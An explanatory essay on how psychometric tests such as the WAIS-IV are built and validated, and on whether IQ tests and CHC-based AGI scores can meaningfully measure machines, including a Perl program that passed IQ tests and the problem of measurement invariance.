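# Why psychometric tests may fail on new kinds of mind, and what a mathematical definition of intelligence would add

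## How a psychometric test is built and validated

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, personality or knowledge of a school subject. It usually does this with a test, which consists of items (single questions or tasks) and a rule for turning the answers into a score. Psychologists designed these tests for people. Researchers have since given them to computer programs, most recently to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, and people often take a high score as a sign of intelligence in the human sense. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this interpretation an error. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the display may well show a number even though the arm has no pulse.

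The same doubt arises for any new kind of mind, meaning a class of subjects, such as chimpanzees or language models, similar enough in origin and workings to be tested as one population. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, the computer scientists Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wrote that the main drawback of using psychometric tests on anything other than people is that "there is no mathematical definition behind them". To judge that complaint, we need to know something about how psychologists make a test and what they check before they trust it.

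### Construct and items

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) is the intelligence test that psychologists most often give to older adolescents and adults. It originated in a scale that David Wechsler published in 1939. The fourth edition, the WAIS-IV of 2008, is a convenient example because Canivez (2010), in *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition*, reported what the publisher's manuals contain and what they leave out.

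Test makers begin with a construct, which is the attribute they want to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Wechsler's construct was general intelligence, which he described as a "global capacity". A description like this can help someone think up tasks, but nobody could compute a score from it.

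The test's designers next choose the tasks. The WAIS-IV has fifteen subtests, each a series of items of one type, such as explaining words, repeating strings of digits or rebuilding a printed pattern with coloured blocks. Wechsler thought that every subtest gives an imperfect estimate of the same general capacity, so the errors partly cancel when the examiner adds up the scores. The examiner calculates the overall score, the Full Scale IQ, from ten core subtests.

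The makers then try the draft items on a sample of people. They drop items that everybody or nobody passes, because these do not distinguish one person from another, and items that strong scorers fail about as often as weak ones. In the process Sühr and colleagues describe, the makers write items, collect responses and fit a statistical model, and repeat these steps until the model fits. They usually hold back some responses to avoid fitting the test to chance features of one sample. For the WAIS-IV, the publisher removed two old subtests that involved handling objects or pictures, introduced three new subtests, and extended many subtests with easier and harder items. The publisher also reported checking for items biased against particular groups, but Canivez found no results of that check in the manual.

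Early test builders used teachers' opinions and children's ages to judge which items had to do with intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale for schoolchildren, the ancestor of modern IQ tests, because its scores tended to agree with what teachers thought of their pupils. An item that more ten-year-olds than seven-year-olds pass is also a candidate, although Cronbach and Meehl would distrust one that followed age too closely, since it would measure little except age. Both guides rely on children growing up and going to school, which has no obvious counterpart for a computer program.

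### How hard is an item?

The older measure of difficulty is the share of the norm group that passes the item. The norm group is the sample that the test's makers use to calibrate the test and later compare every score against. If 550 people out of 2,200 pass, the item has a difficulty of 0.25, so a lower number means a harder item. The figure depends on the group as well as the item, and a class of engineering students might well produce 0.50 on the same question.

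Item response theory, a later family of models, tries to pull the two apart. It gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and in a common version the probability that the person passes the item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so the difficulty b is the ability at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around that point.

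If an item has a = 1.5 and b = 1, and the norm group has an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, an average person in that group has an 18 per cent chance of passing, because exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and P = 1/5.48. A person one standard deviation above average has a 50 per cent chance, and a person two above has an 82 per cent chance. If abilities in the norm group follow a bell-shaped normal curve, about a quarter of the group will pass. In a stronger group, with an average θ of 1 and the same spread, half will pass, although b is still 1.

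This measure of difficulty is only partly independent of the norm group. It holds across groups only if the same curve fits both, so that people of equal ability have equal chances whichever group they come from, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. The zero point of the scale also has to be chosen, because the formula contains only the difference between θ and b, and adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes none of its predictions. Test makers usually set zero at the average of their norm group. If they had calibrated on the stronger group, the same item would have had b = 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe hope to do without a norm group and derive difficulty from the complexity of the task itself.

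### Norms and reliability

A raw total of 310 points is hard to interpret without knowing how other people score. To provide that comparison, the publisher of the WAIS-IV tested 2,200 people aged 16 to 90, chosen so that age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and region of the United States roughly matched the census figures of October 2005. The publisher divided them into thirteen age groups and converted scores within each, so that a person of 70 is compared with others of about 70. The Full Scale IQ is scaled to have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so someone who is z standard deviations above the average for their age group has an IQ of 100 + 15z. For example, a person who does better than 84 per cent of the group is one standard deviation above the average and has an IQ of 115.

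IQ was once a quotient, a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age. Now, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out, the Q is left over from that definition, and the number gives only a person's standing among other people. If every adult became a better reasoner overnight, the average in the next norm group would still be 100. Publishers renew their norms partly for this reason. Pearson, which publishes the WAIS-5, collected new norms for it in 2023 and 2024, from 2,020 people according to its *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025).

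The WAIS-IV scale also stops at 40 and 160, four standard deviations below and above the mean. On a normal curve, only about one person in 30,000 scores above 160, so a sample of 2,200 people will most likely include none. The outermost scores therefore depend on curves that the publisher fitted and smoothed. A subject far more or far less able than any person can't be compared with anyone.

Reliability is the consistency of scores. It can be estimated by splitting the test in two and checking how well the halves agree. Estimated this way, the reliability of the WAIS-IV's Full Scale IQ is .97 to .98, where 1 would mean no random error. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability. With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of .98, that is 15 × √0.02, or about 2 points. Canivez calls such figures a best case because they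 leave out examiner mistakes and changes over time. The publisher also tested 298 people twice, on average 22 days apart. Their scores were fairly stable but tended to rise the second time because of practice, most of all on the visual puzzles.

High reliability does not show what a score measures. Shoe size can be measured very reliably, for example, but it is not a measure of intelligence. A program that returns the same answers every time would have perfect retest reliability on any test, including one it had memorised.

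### Factor analysis and *g*

Wechsler assumed that his subtests have something in common. Factor analysis is the method for checking this, and Cronbach and Meehl illustrate it with a thought experiment. A researcher with only a vague notion of "intellect" assembles seven subtests: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, finding similarities, reaction time, dividing a line in half by eye, and telling two close touches on the skin apart. The researcher gives them to many people and correlates the scores. People who score high on any one of vocabulary, arithmetic, information and similarities tend to score high on the other three, while each of the remaining subtests correlates with no other subtest.

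Factor analysis accounts for a pattern like this by supposing one or more unobserved quantities, the factors, on which people differ and which show up in several scores at once. The factor loading is how strongly a given score varies with the factor in a given population. In the notation of Sühr and colleagues, the score on item i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the factor, α_i a constant, ε_i noise and λ_i the loading, which equals Cov(X_i, ξ)/Var(ξ). If all the quantities are on a standard scale and there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of .8, .7 and .6 will then correlate at .56, .48 and .42. The analyst has only the correlations and works backwards from them to the loadings.

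In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Analysts extract a general factor, called *g*, from these positive correlations. On the WAIS-IV every subtest correlates positively with every other, and the publisher's analysis supported a model with *g* at the top and four narrower factors below it. Canivez accepts the model as a test of theory, but he regrets that the publisher ran only the kind of factor analysis that checks a structure proposed in advance, and that the manual does not give how much of the difference between people is due to *g*.

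Variance and covariance are properties of a population, so if only one person existed, there would be no loadings and no *g* to extract, however clever that person was. The analysis also doesn't show what the factor means. In the thought experiment, the researcher first decides that intelligence must be skill with words, but has to reconsider when a block-building test with mimed instructions loads heavily on the same factor.

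### What counts as evidence of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl listed four types of evidence. The first three are that the score predicts a later outcome, such as success in a job; that it agrees with another measurement taken at the same time; and that the items fairly sample a field with agreed limits, as in a spelling test. These three are not enough for intelligence, because no outside measurement is good enough to serve as the standard and nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl proposed the fourth type, construct validation, for such cases.

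In construct validation, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observations. For example, people with more of the attribute should do better at school, and certain illnesses should lower it. The test could fail any of these predictions. For the WAIS-IV, the publisher compared the Full Scale IQ of 93 high-school students with their scores on a battery of school-achievement tests, and the correlations with the main achievement scores ran from .65 to .88. Groups with intellectual disability, brain injury or Alzheimer's disease, and a group of gifted people, mostly differed from matched controls in the expected direction. Many of these groups were small, and Canivez asks for replications.

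As such results accumulate, psychologists can come to trust the test more than the standard that first justified it. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the thermometer, which people at first trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later trusted over that sense. If three teachers today complain that a child with an IQ of 135 is stupid, the psychologist looks for an explanation in the child's study habits or in the teachers. But Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that psychology's networks are thin, and wrote that where many strands are missing, the implicit definition of the construct is "disturbingly loose".

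Psychologists have argued about validity ever since. Samuel Messick widened construct validation into an overall judgement on whether evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores, and the profession's official standards have largely followed him. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017), by the same three, reduces the question to whether the sentence "scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true. They argue that researchers should study the process that leads from the attribute to the answer, instead of correlations with other attributes.

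For a new kind of mind, the disagreement matters less than one might expect, because both approaches depend on knowledge about people. Cronbach and Meehl's approach relies on a network of laws about people. To apply the approach of Borsboom and colleagues, one needs to know the process that produces the answers, which has been studied, if at all, in people.

### The complaint of 2010

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered psychometric tests effective for humans, quick to give and quite stable for the same person over time. They had several objections to using them on other kinds of mind. The first they listed was that the tests lack a mathematical definition of intelligence, and another was that fairly simple, specialised programs could cheat on them.

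Psychometrics already uses a lot of mathematics, as the formulas above show. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe item response theory, together with items generated from theories of cognition, as promising. Borsboom (2006) describes a century of rapid development in psychometric modelling and regrets only that so little of it has reached everyday psychological testing. But this mathematics models responses. It starts from a table of people and their answers and finds the abilities, difficulties and loadings that fit the table best. Nothing in the equation for P is specific to intelligence. If the answers came from a questionnaire about football, the same equation would produce a θ for interest in football. Psychologists interpret θ as intelligence because of the items they chose and the network of findings about people who score high or low.

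A mathematical definition of the kind discussed here would calculate a subject's level of intelligence from what it does in precisely described tasks, without reference to how any other subject performs, just as speed is distance divided by time whether or not anything else is moving. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concede that a definition of intelligence does not by itself provide a way to measure it.

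The complaint contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is about meaning: the construct has no definition apart from the norm group. This is plainly true of the score, since an IQ of 115 is only a position among people. It is more debatable for the attribute behind the score. Borsboom and colleagues would reply that an attribute can exist and affect scores before anyone can define it, as temperature did before there was a theory of heat. The claim would then be that psychologists cannot yet define what they are measuring in terms that would fit another kind of subject. Physicists can do this for temperature. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, they treat the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room as one quantity because a theory connects the two, although no single instrument could measure both.

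The other claim, about evidence, is that validating a test on one group gives no assurance that it works on another. This would remain a problem even with a perfect definition. Temperature has an exact definition, but a mercury thermometer doesn't work in liquid nitrogen because the mercury freezes. Conversely, a test with no definition behind it might work on a second group, and researchers could find out by trying it.

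### From a sample of adults to one more subject

Evidence from the sample used to build a test can also apply to people outside it. A psychologist who tests a forty-year-old woman today can read her score with confidence, even though she was almost certainly not among the 2,200 people sampled, for two reasons. First, the publisher chose the sample to represent adults in the United States, and she is one, so the loadings and difficulties estimated from it should hold for the group she belongs to, within a margin that statisticians can calculate. Second, like the people in the sample, she has a human brain, learned a language as a child and went to some kind of school, so whatever leads from ability to a right answer in them probably does so in her.

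The WAIS-IV norms have limits even among adults, the group the test was made for. The publisher excluded from the norm sample anyone with uncorrected poor sight or hearing, an impairment of the arms or hands that would slow the tasks down, or an illness or medication that might affect the results. It also set conditions on language. Egeland (2014), in *Klinisk utprøving av wais-iv*, examined the Scandinavian version in a mixed group of patients and concluded that blind trust in the norms can weaken both reliability and validity for people with learning difficulties.

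Neither support holds for a machine. No one sampled it from the adult population, so we cannot calculate a margin of error, and the loadings and difficulties may not carry over. Sühr and colleagues call this a population mismatch. The machine also does not produce its answers the way people do. The test includes digit repetition because people who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to have good vocabularies and be good at puzzles, but a few lines of code can repeat a million digits and do nothing else. Sühr and colleagues add that the construct itself may not fit machines, since psychologists abstracted it from the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives.

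Researchers disagree about whether a norm group could be drawn from machines instead. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought a "machine IQ" made no sense, because artificial systems are neither a species nor a homogeneous sample. Sühr and colleagues, who are more hopeful about tests made for AI, consider the question open. They count about 4,500 language models on one public leaderboard, many of them variants of a few originals, and note that researchers have not agreed whether a single model corresponds to one person or to a whole population.

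The evidence gathered on adults does not show whether a machine's score on a human test is meaningful. Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this. Some would give human tests to any mind that can take them, because they think a problem that requires intelligence from people is informative whoever solves it. Others would keep the methods of psychometrics but gather new evidence of validity for each kind of mind, with new items and constructs where necessary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would first define intelligence mathematically for any possible subject and then derive the test from the definition. Others would give up the single scale, because they think minds differ in too many ways to be compared with one number.

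## The case for giving human tests to any mind

Psychologists can give a test and study the results without first defining what the test measures. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring argued that they had to begin this way. He wrote that "measurable intelligence is simply what the tests of intelligence test", until further observation allowed psychologists to extend the definition. Boring meant this definition to be provisional and based it on facts that anyone could check, though psychology teachers often present it as empty and circular. People's scores differ widely, people cannot change their scores much by trying harder, and they rank in roughly the same order on different intelligence tests. For the time being, "intelligence" is a name for whatever makes the results agree, and psychologists can learn more about it by correlating the scores with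 other things people do.

The same reasoning applies to a machine. If it scores 110, it has as much of what the test measures as a person who scores 110, and asking whether it is "really" intelligent adds nothing that anyone could observe. Examiners already treat people this way when they accept a right answer reached by an unusual method.

Boring did not go so far. He compared intelligence to power in physics, and a special ability such as arithmetic to a machine that uses that power for a particular purpose. Power can be observed only through a machine, so every test measures a mixture of intelligence and special ability. Psychologists of his day tested animals with mazes and puzzle boxes, but Boring would not call such a task an intelligence test unless someone showed that it correlated with intelligence.

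*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes Charles Spearman's principle of the indifference of the indicator, which holds that any test is useful for measuring intelligence provided that it correlates with *g*. The content of the task does not matter, so a block puzzle and a vocabulary list will do equally well if they correlate equally well with *g*. Anyone testing an unfamiliar subject can therefore replace tasks that need hands or ears with others that have the same correlation.

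But Boring's dictum and Spearman's principle fit together less well than they seem to. The principle works best if *g* is a real cause that exists apart from any particular set of tests. Some psychologists now explain the correlations without such a cause, suggesting that memory, vocabulary and reasoning become correlated because they help one another develop during childhood. The total score would then be an index, like a stock-market average. Boring would be literally right, because there would be nothing behind the total for the test to measure, but the choice of tasks would matter a great deal, because a different set would make a different index. If *g* is a cause, someone who gives the test to a machine needs a reason to think *g* operates in it. If *g* is an index, the tester needs a reason to calculate it for anything other than people, since psychologists chose its contents because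 the total predicts how people do at school and at work.

### Measuring before defining

Physics provides the best precedent for testing first and defining later. In the 1710s Daniel Fahrenheit was making thermometers that agreed with one another, and in 1742 Anders Celsius proposed a scale with a hundred degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose a definition of temperature that was independent of the behaviour of any particular substance until 1848. By then physicists had used thermometers for more than a century, and the theory of heat relied on their measurements. If they had waited for a definition before measuring anything, they might never have found one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prefer the opposite order for machine intelligence. They want a definition first, then a workable way to measure it, and only then systems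 built to do well on the measurement.

Before physicists had a theory, they could judge a thermometer in two ways. They could check whether instruments agreed. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so he preferred air. They could also use fixed points. The melting point of pure ice is nearly the same everywhere, as is the boiling point of water at a given air pressure. An instrument maker could mark both points on a new thermometer and divide the distance between them.

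Boring's observations show that mental tests do well on agreement, at least when people take them, but a fixed point is much harder to find. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had already complained that numbers make an intelligence test look like a foot rule or a pair of scales. People have learned to isolate length and weight, he wrote, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, and they can check a ruler against an agreed standard.

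The most obvious reference point for a score, the norm group's average, changes whenever the publisher collects new norms and depends on which group the tester picks. MIT Technology Review (2015) reported that an AI system had scored as well as a four-year-old on an IQ test. A computer program has no age, so nothing about it determines whether to compare it with four-year-olds or adults.

A tester could instead give every subject the same items and treat them as fixed points, like the melting point of ice on a thermometer. That works only if each item is equally hard for every subject, which is in doubt. A perfect score is no better as a fixed point, because the subject might have answered harder questions too. The best candidate may be the score from blind guessing, which on questions with four options averages one in four for a person, an animal or a program. But this fixes only the bottom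 of the scale. A thermometer needs a second fixed point, and nobody knows of a performance that takes the same amount of intelligence in every possible subject.

The history of the thermometer is therefore a good reason to give the tests to machines, but a weaker reason to believe the first score, because physicists came to trust their instruments after a long period of comparing them with other instruments on many different substances.

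### Challenges to computer builders

In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved intelligence-test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Bringsjord and Schimanski's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003) proposed reviving this line of work as Psychometric AI, which would aim to build systems that do well on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. They expected readers to find this definition of AI "preposterously narrow", and replied first that some of the tests are much richer than people think. Their definition also requires all the tests, so a program written for one type of question would be a step on the way but would not meet the standard.

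The psychologist Detterman (2011) made a similar offer in *A challenge to Watson*, after IBM's program Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed that specialists in human intelligence assemble a unique battery of tests for any computer whose builders accepted, and calculate an actual IQ score for it. He considered this the same challenge that people face when they take an IQ test.

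The challenge had two levels. At the first, the programmers could give the computer data and algorithms for organising it after the fact. At the second, they had to supply every algorithm before the data, and the information had to organise itself, as Detterman thought it does in people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo take the first level to mean that programmers know the type of test in advance. They quote Detterman as reserving "truly intelligent" for computers that pass the second. Evidently he cared about how a computer had come by its ability, as well as whether its answers were right.

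Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, though critics of giving IQ tests to machines, agreed with Detterman that these tests are a much better way to evaluate machines than feats such as winning at chess or *Jeopardy!*. They also agreed that IQ tests are more practical and informative than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. An IQ test at least covers several kinds of task, while a program that can beat everybody at chess may be unable to do anything else.

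### A score for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about AGI largely without reference to the research on human tests, although psychologists have long had a definition of general intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the debate to that research. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. This theory summarises about a century of factor analyses of human test scores as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now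 follow CHC theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total, and divide the marks for each among narrower ones. For on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 per cent, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is one test of adaptation, the subject has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards after being told "right" or "wrong" on each attempt. The definition describes the tasks and gives examples, but doesn't set fixed questions. Graders use the best tests available at the time and judge whether the AI can do each task.

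| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

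The two systems are language models from OpenAI. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes GPT-5's gains mainly to its handling of images and sound, its mathematics and its ability to take in much longer text at once. Neither model could store new memories for later, such as an address a user had mentioned earlier in the day. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it act and keep notes. The 57 per cent score describes one model from 2025 and is probably well below what current systems would get.

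Critics have mostly gone after the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for a complete lack of memory. He replaces it with a family of averages,

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s_n are the scores on the separate abilities. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down further. Near p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = -1 the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from -1 to 1. GPT-5, which had a total of 58 per cent in the version he used, drops to 24, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7.

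These lower figures are no more reliable than the originals. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores. If the replacement were a hundred times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would be multiplied by the tenth root of 100, about 1.6, taking it from 16 to about 25 per cent without any change in the model. Fourati also notes that his figure is closer than the simple average to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, but two models are too few to decide between formulas. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 per cent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

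Taking the list of abilities from people raises a deeper difficulty. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) acknowledges that CHC theory can keep a battery from consisting entirely of one familiar kind of task. But the theory came from correlations among people's scores, and arranging a machine's tests under its headings does not show that the machine's abilities are related in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the approach highly for building on a century of test construction and for stating exactly whom it compares machines with. It also distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed for their own purposes, from the adaptation and weighting of the tests, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose for the purpose of judging AI.

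Hendrycks and colleagues also care how a machine gets its answers. They describe "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. A model may reread a very long record of past conversations because it cannot remember them, or look facts up because it cannot recall them reliably. They warn that this creates a brittle illusion of generality. They may be right, but then a grader cannot rely on correct answers alone. The grader must also judge which ways of reaching an answer are genuine, and here that judgment is based on a theory of people.

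### A program that passes IQ tests

When Detterman issued his challenge, a small program had already done quite well on IQ tests. Sanghi and Dowe had written it in about 960 lines of Perl and presented it in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003). Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later described it as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

Sanghi and Dowe looked through a variety of IQ tests and found that a few types of question kept coming up. Their program identifies a question's type by searching for keywords. If it finds "what" or "insert" along with "number" and "sequence", for example, it treats the question as a number series. It then checks the series against patterns that IQ tests often use. In 7, 10, 13, 16 the numbers rise by a constant amount, in 3, 6, 12, 24 they double, and in 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 each number after the first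 two is the sum of the two before it. Once a pattern fits, the program calculates the next number. Another type of question asks for letters that finish one word and begin another, as in "wi..nt". The program searches a list of 25,143 words until it finds letters that fit both, such as "re", for "wire" and "rent".

The program had no method for grids of numbers, directions, comparisons, codes, pictures or finding the odd one out. For each question it could not attempt, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, where n was the number of options, because that is the long-run average from guessing. Four picture questions with four options each would add one mark to its score, although it had not processed any of them. They also retyped most of the other questions in a form the program could handle, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt".

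| Test | Program's IQ score | Average for people |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eysenck, tests 1 to 8 | 107.5, 107.5, 101, 103.25, 107.5, 95, 112.5, 110 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| **Average of the twelve** | **96.27** | **92–108** |

The program scored above 100 on eight of the twelve tests, but its overall average is misleadingly high. The psychologist Hans Eysenck, whose *Know Your Own I.Q.* was a Penguin paperback, wrote eight of the tests, and the program averaged about 106 on those. It averaged about 78 on the other four, which came from websites. None of the twelve was a professional test like the WAIS, which an examiner gives in person. Even by the standards of IQ testing, it would be an exaggeration to say that the 960-line program had the intelligence of an average adult.

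A defender of human tests can point to this unevenness. Sanghi and Dowe wrote that it would be abnormal for a subject to get over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another, and their program came close to that with scores of 112.5 and 59. Regnault would have rejected thermometers that disagreed so badly. Testers who require several batteries to agree before they believe a score will catch this program. They might not catch its successor, because the low scores came from questions on language and general knowledge and from formats the program could not handle, and a programmer with more time could write rules for many of those.

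The more serious problem is that a high score may not show what else the test-taker can do. Psychologists use a test of a few dozen tasks to draw conclusions about thousands of others. This works for people because nobody is built to continue number series, so someone who does it well must be using abilities that they were born with or acquired for other purposes, and that they can use elsewhere. Coaching weakens the inference a little, as the practice effects on the WAIS-IV show, but a coached person still has the rest of a human mind. Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program has only its rules for IQ questions.

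A reader who saw only the program's scores, all around 107, could not tell it from a slightly above-average adult. Using a human test therefore relies on the unstated assumption that the subject was not made for it, and somebody has to check that before the score means anything. A mathematical definition does not by itself remove the need for this check, since the same program also did slightly better than people on the C-test, a set of series problems derived from such a definition.

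### A broader, secret battery

The natural reply is to make the test broader and keep it secret. Sanghi and Dowe admitted that their Perl program would fail a test that avoided the usual types of question, while a person would probably understand most of it. Detterman offered a unique battery of tests for the same purpose. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accepted that Detterman's colleagues could assemble tests that an average person would pass and the program would fail.

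They thought such a battery would work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. A CAPTCHA can be any problem that almost everybody can solve and current software can't, so it separates people from machines very well. But reading distorted letters takes little thought, and nobody regards it as an intelligence test. Once software can solve one kind, websites need a harder one, until some intelligent people struggle too. Psychologists would likewise have to replace their battery every few years as AI improved, and they would choose tasks by how well they tell people from machines, which has no particular connection with how well the tasks measure intelligence in people.

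Builders do target particular types of question. Gizmag reported that programs for number series and picture matrices generally scored below 100 until Claes Strannegård, a researcher in Gothenburg, set out to design a smarter one. Still, the comparison with CAPTCHAs applies only if the psychologists pick tasks because machines fail them. They could instead draw tasks at random from everything that has proved useful with people, including some that machines do well. Bringsjord and Schimanski's standard avoids the objection because it requires a system to pass every validated test, so nobody selects the tests. But builders can study published tests in advance, and keeping a battery secret prevents this only until they have learned from its first few uses what to expect.

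Detterman's second level is more fundamental because it restricts how the computer gets its ability as well as which questions it sees. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued that the Perl program came fairly close to this level, since it passed tests it had not seen before. This seems generous, because its programmers had studied the types of question and written the rules for them, so nothing in the program organised itself.

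A language model has a better claim than the Perl program, because its builders fix the learning procedure first and most of its abilities come from the data. But the data may include many IQ questions. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) warns that training data are now so large that it is very hard to tell how much they overlap with the tests, and that a rising score could partly reflect this overlap. It also repeats an older worry that, if IQ becomes the goal, developers will train systems on one subtest after another without making them better at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase the questions or use similar but distinct ones. This should expose a model that has memorised the answers, but it will be less effective against one that has practised on thousands of questions of the same type. The Perl program had not memorised any answers either.

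## The case for validating a test anew on each kind of mind

Testers who keep the questions secret or rephrase them still have to find out what a machine's right answers are evidence of. Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop borrowing human tests and repeat the validation for machines. They regard it as a mistake to read a machine's score as an amount of a human trait. That reading is legitimate only after researchers have used data from machines to re-establish the measurement model, the equations that connect the trait to the answers.

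Sühr and colleagues think nobody can prove that language models lack intelligence or personality, and they don't claim to know it. But researchers can investigate whether the human measurement model accounts for differences among machines' answers as well as it does for differences among people's. Much of this position's appeal is that it replaces an argument about the nature of machines with a question that data could settle.

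A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. People who publish a new one often support it by showing that models with high scores on older benchmarks do well on theirs too. Sühr and colleagues also reject this shortcut, using an invented example, "IntelliBench", whose makers say it measures general intelligence. If the older benchmarks do not measure intelligence, agreeing with them counts against IntelliBench. The agreement could come from the amount of computing used to train each model, since models trained with more computing tend to do better on everything.

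### Measurement invariance

The property that researchers would have to establish is measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave a definition that he credited to the psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. With X for the scores and ξ for the level of the construct, it reads

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores and the bar means "given". Once we know a subject's level of the construct, learning which group the subject belongs to should not change the scores we expect. The groups may still differ in ξ as much as they like. If chimpanzees have less of some ability than people, they will get lower scores on an invariant test of it, and they should.

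Nobody can observe ξ, so psychometricians check the definition indirectly, through the item model X = α + λξ + ε. They estimate the constant α, the loading λ and the variance of the noise ε in each group and see which agree across groups. There are four levels of agreement, each adding a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What has to match across groups | What a tester may then compare |
|---|---|---|
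| Configural | Which tests load on which factor, and the sign of each loading | Only how the abilities are organised |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Differences between members of one group with differences between members of another |
| Scalar | Also the constants α | The groups' average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the variance of the noise ε | Individual scores, for instance against one pass mark |

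Meredith called the scalar level strong factorial invariance. Even the strict level falls slightly short of his definition, because it concerns only averages and variances, while the definition covers the whole distribution. In practice, analysts first let each group have its own values, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the constants, then the noise. At each step they check how much worse the equations fit the scores, and they stop when the fit drops too far.

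Suppose an item has α = 2 and λ = 1 among people. Leaving noise aside, a person who scores 4 must have ξ = 2, because 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. Suppose the same item has α = 4 and λ = 0 among machines. Every machine then scores 4, whether its ξ is 0, 2 or 50, so the score gives no information about ξ. Digit repetition is probably close to this case, because it is trivial for a computer program.

An item with α = 3 and λ = 1 among machines falls between these cases, because it is invariant at the metric level but not the scalar one. Two machines that score 4 and 5 differ by one unit of ξ, as would two people with those scores. But the machine that scores 4 has ξ = 1, half that of a person with the same score. Hirschfeld and von Brachel note in *Multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis* that if the relation between construct and score may vary, a difference in average scores could be due to either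 the construct or the relation.

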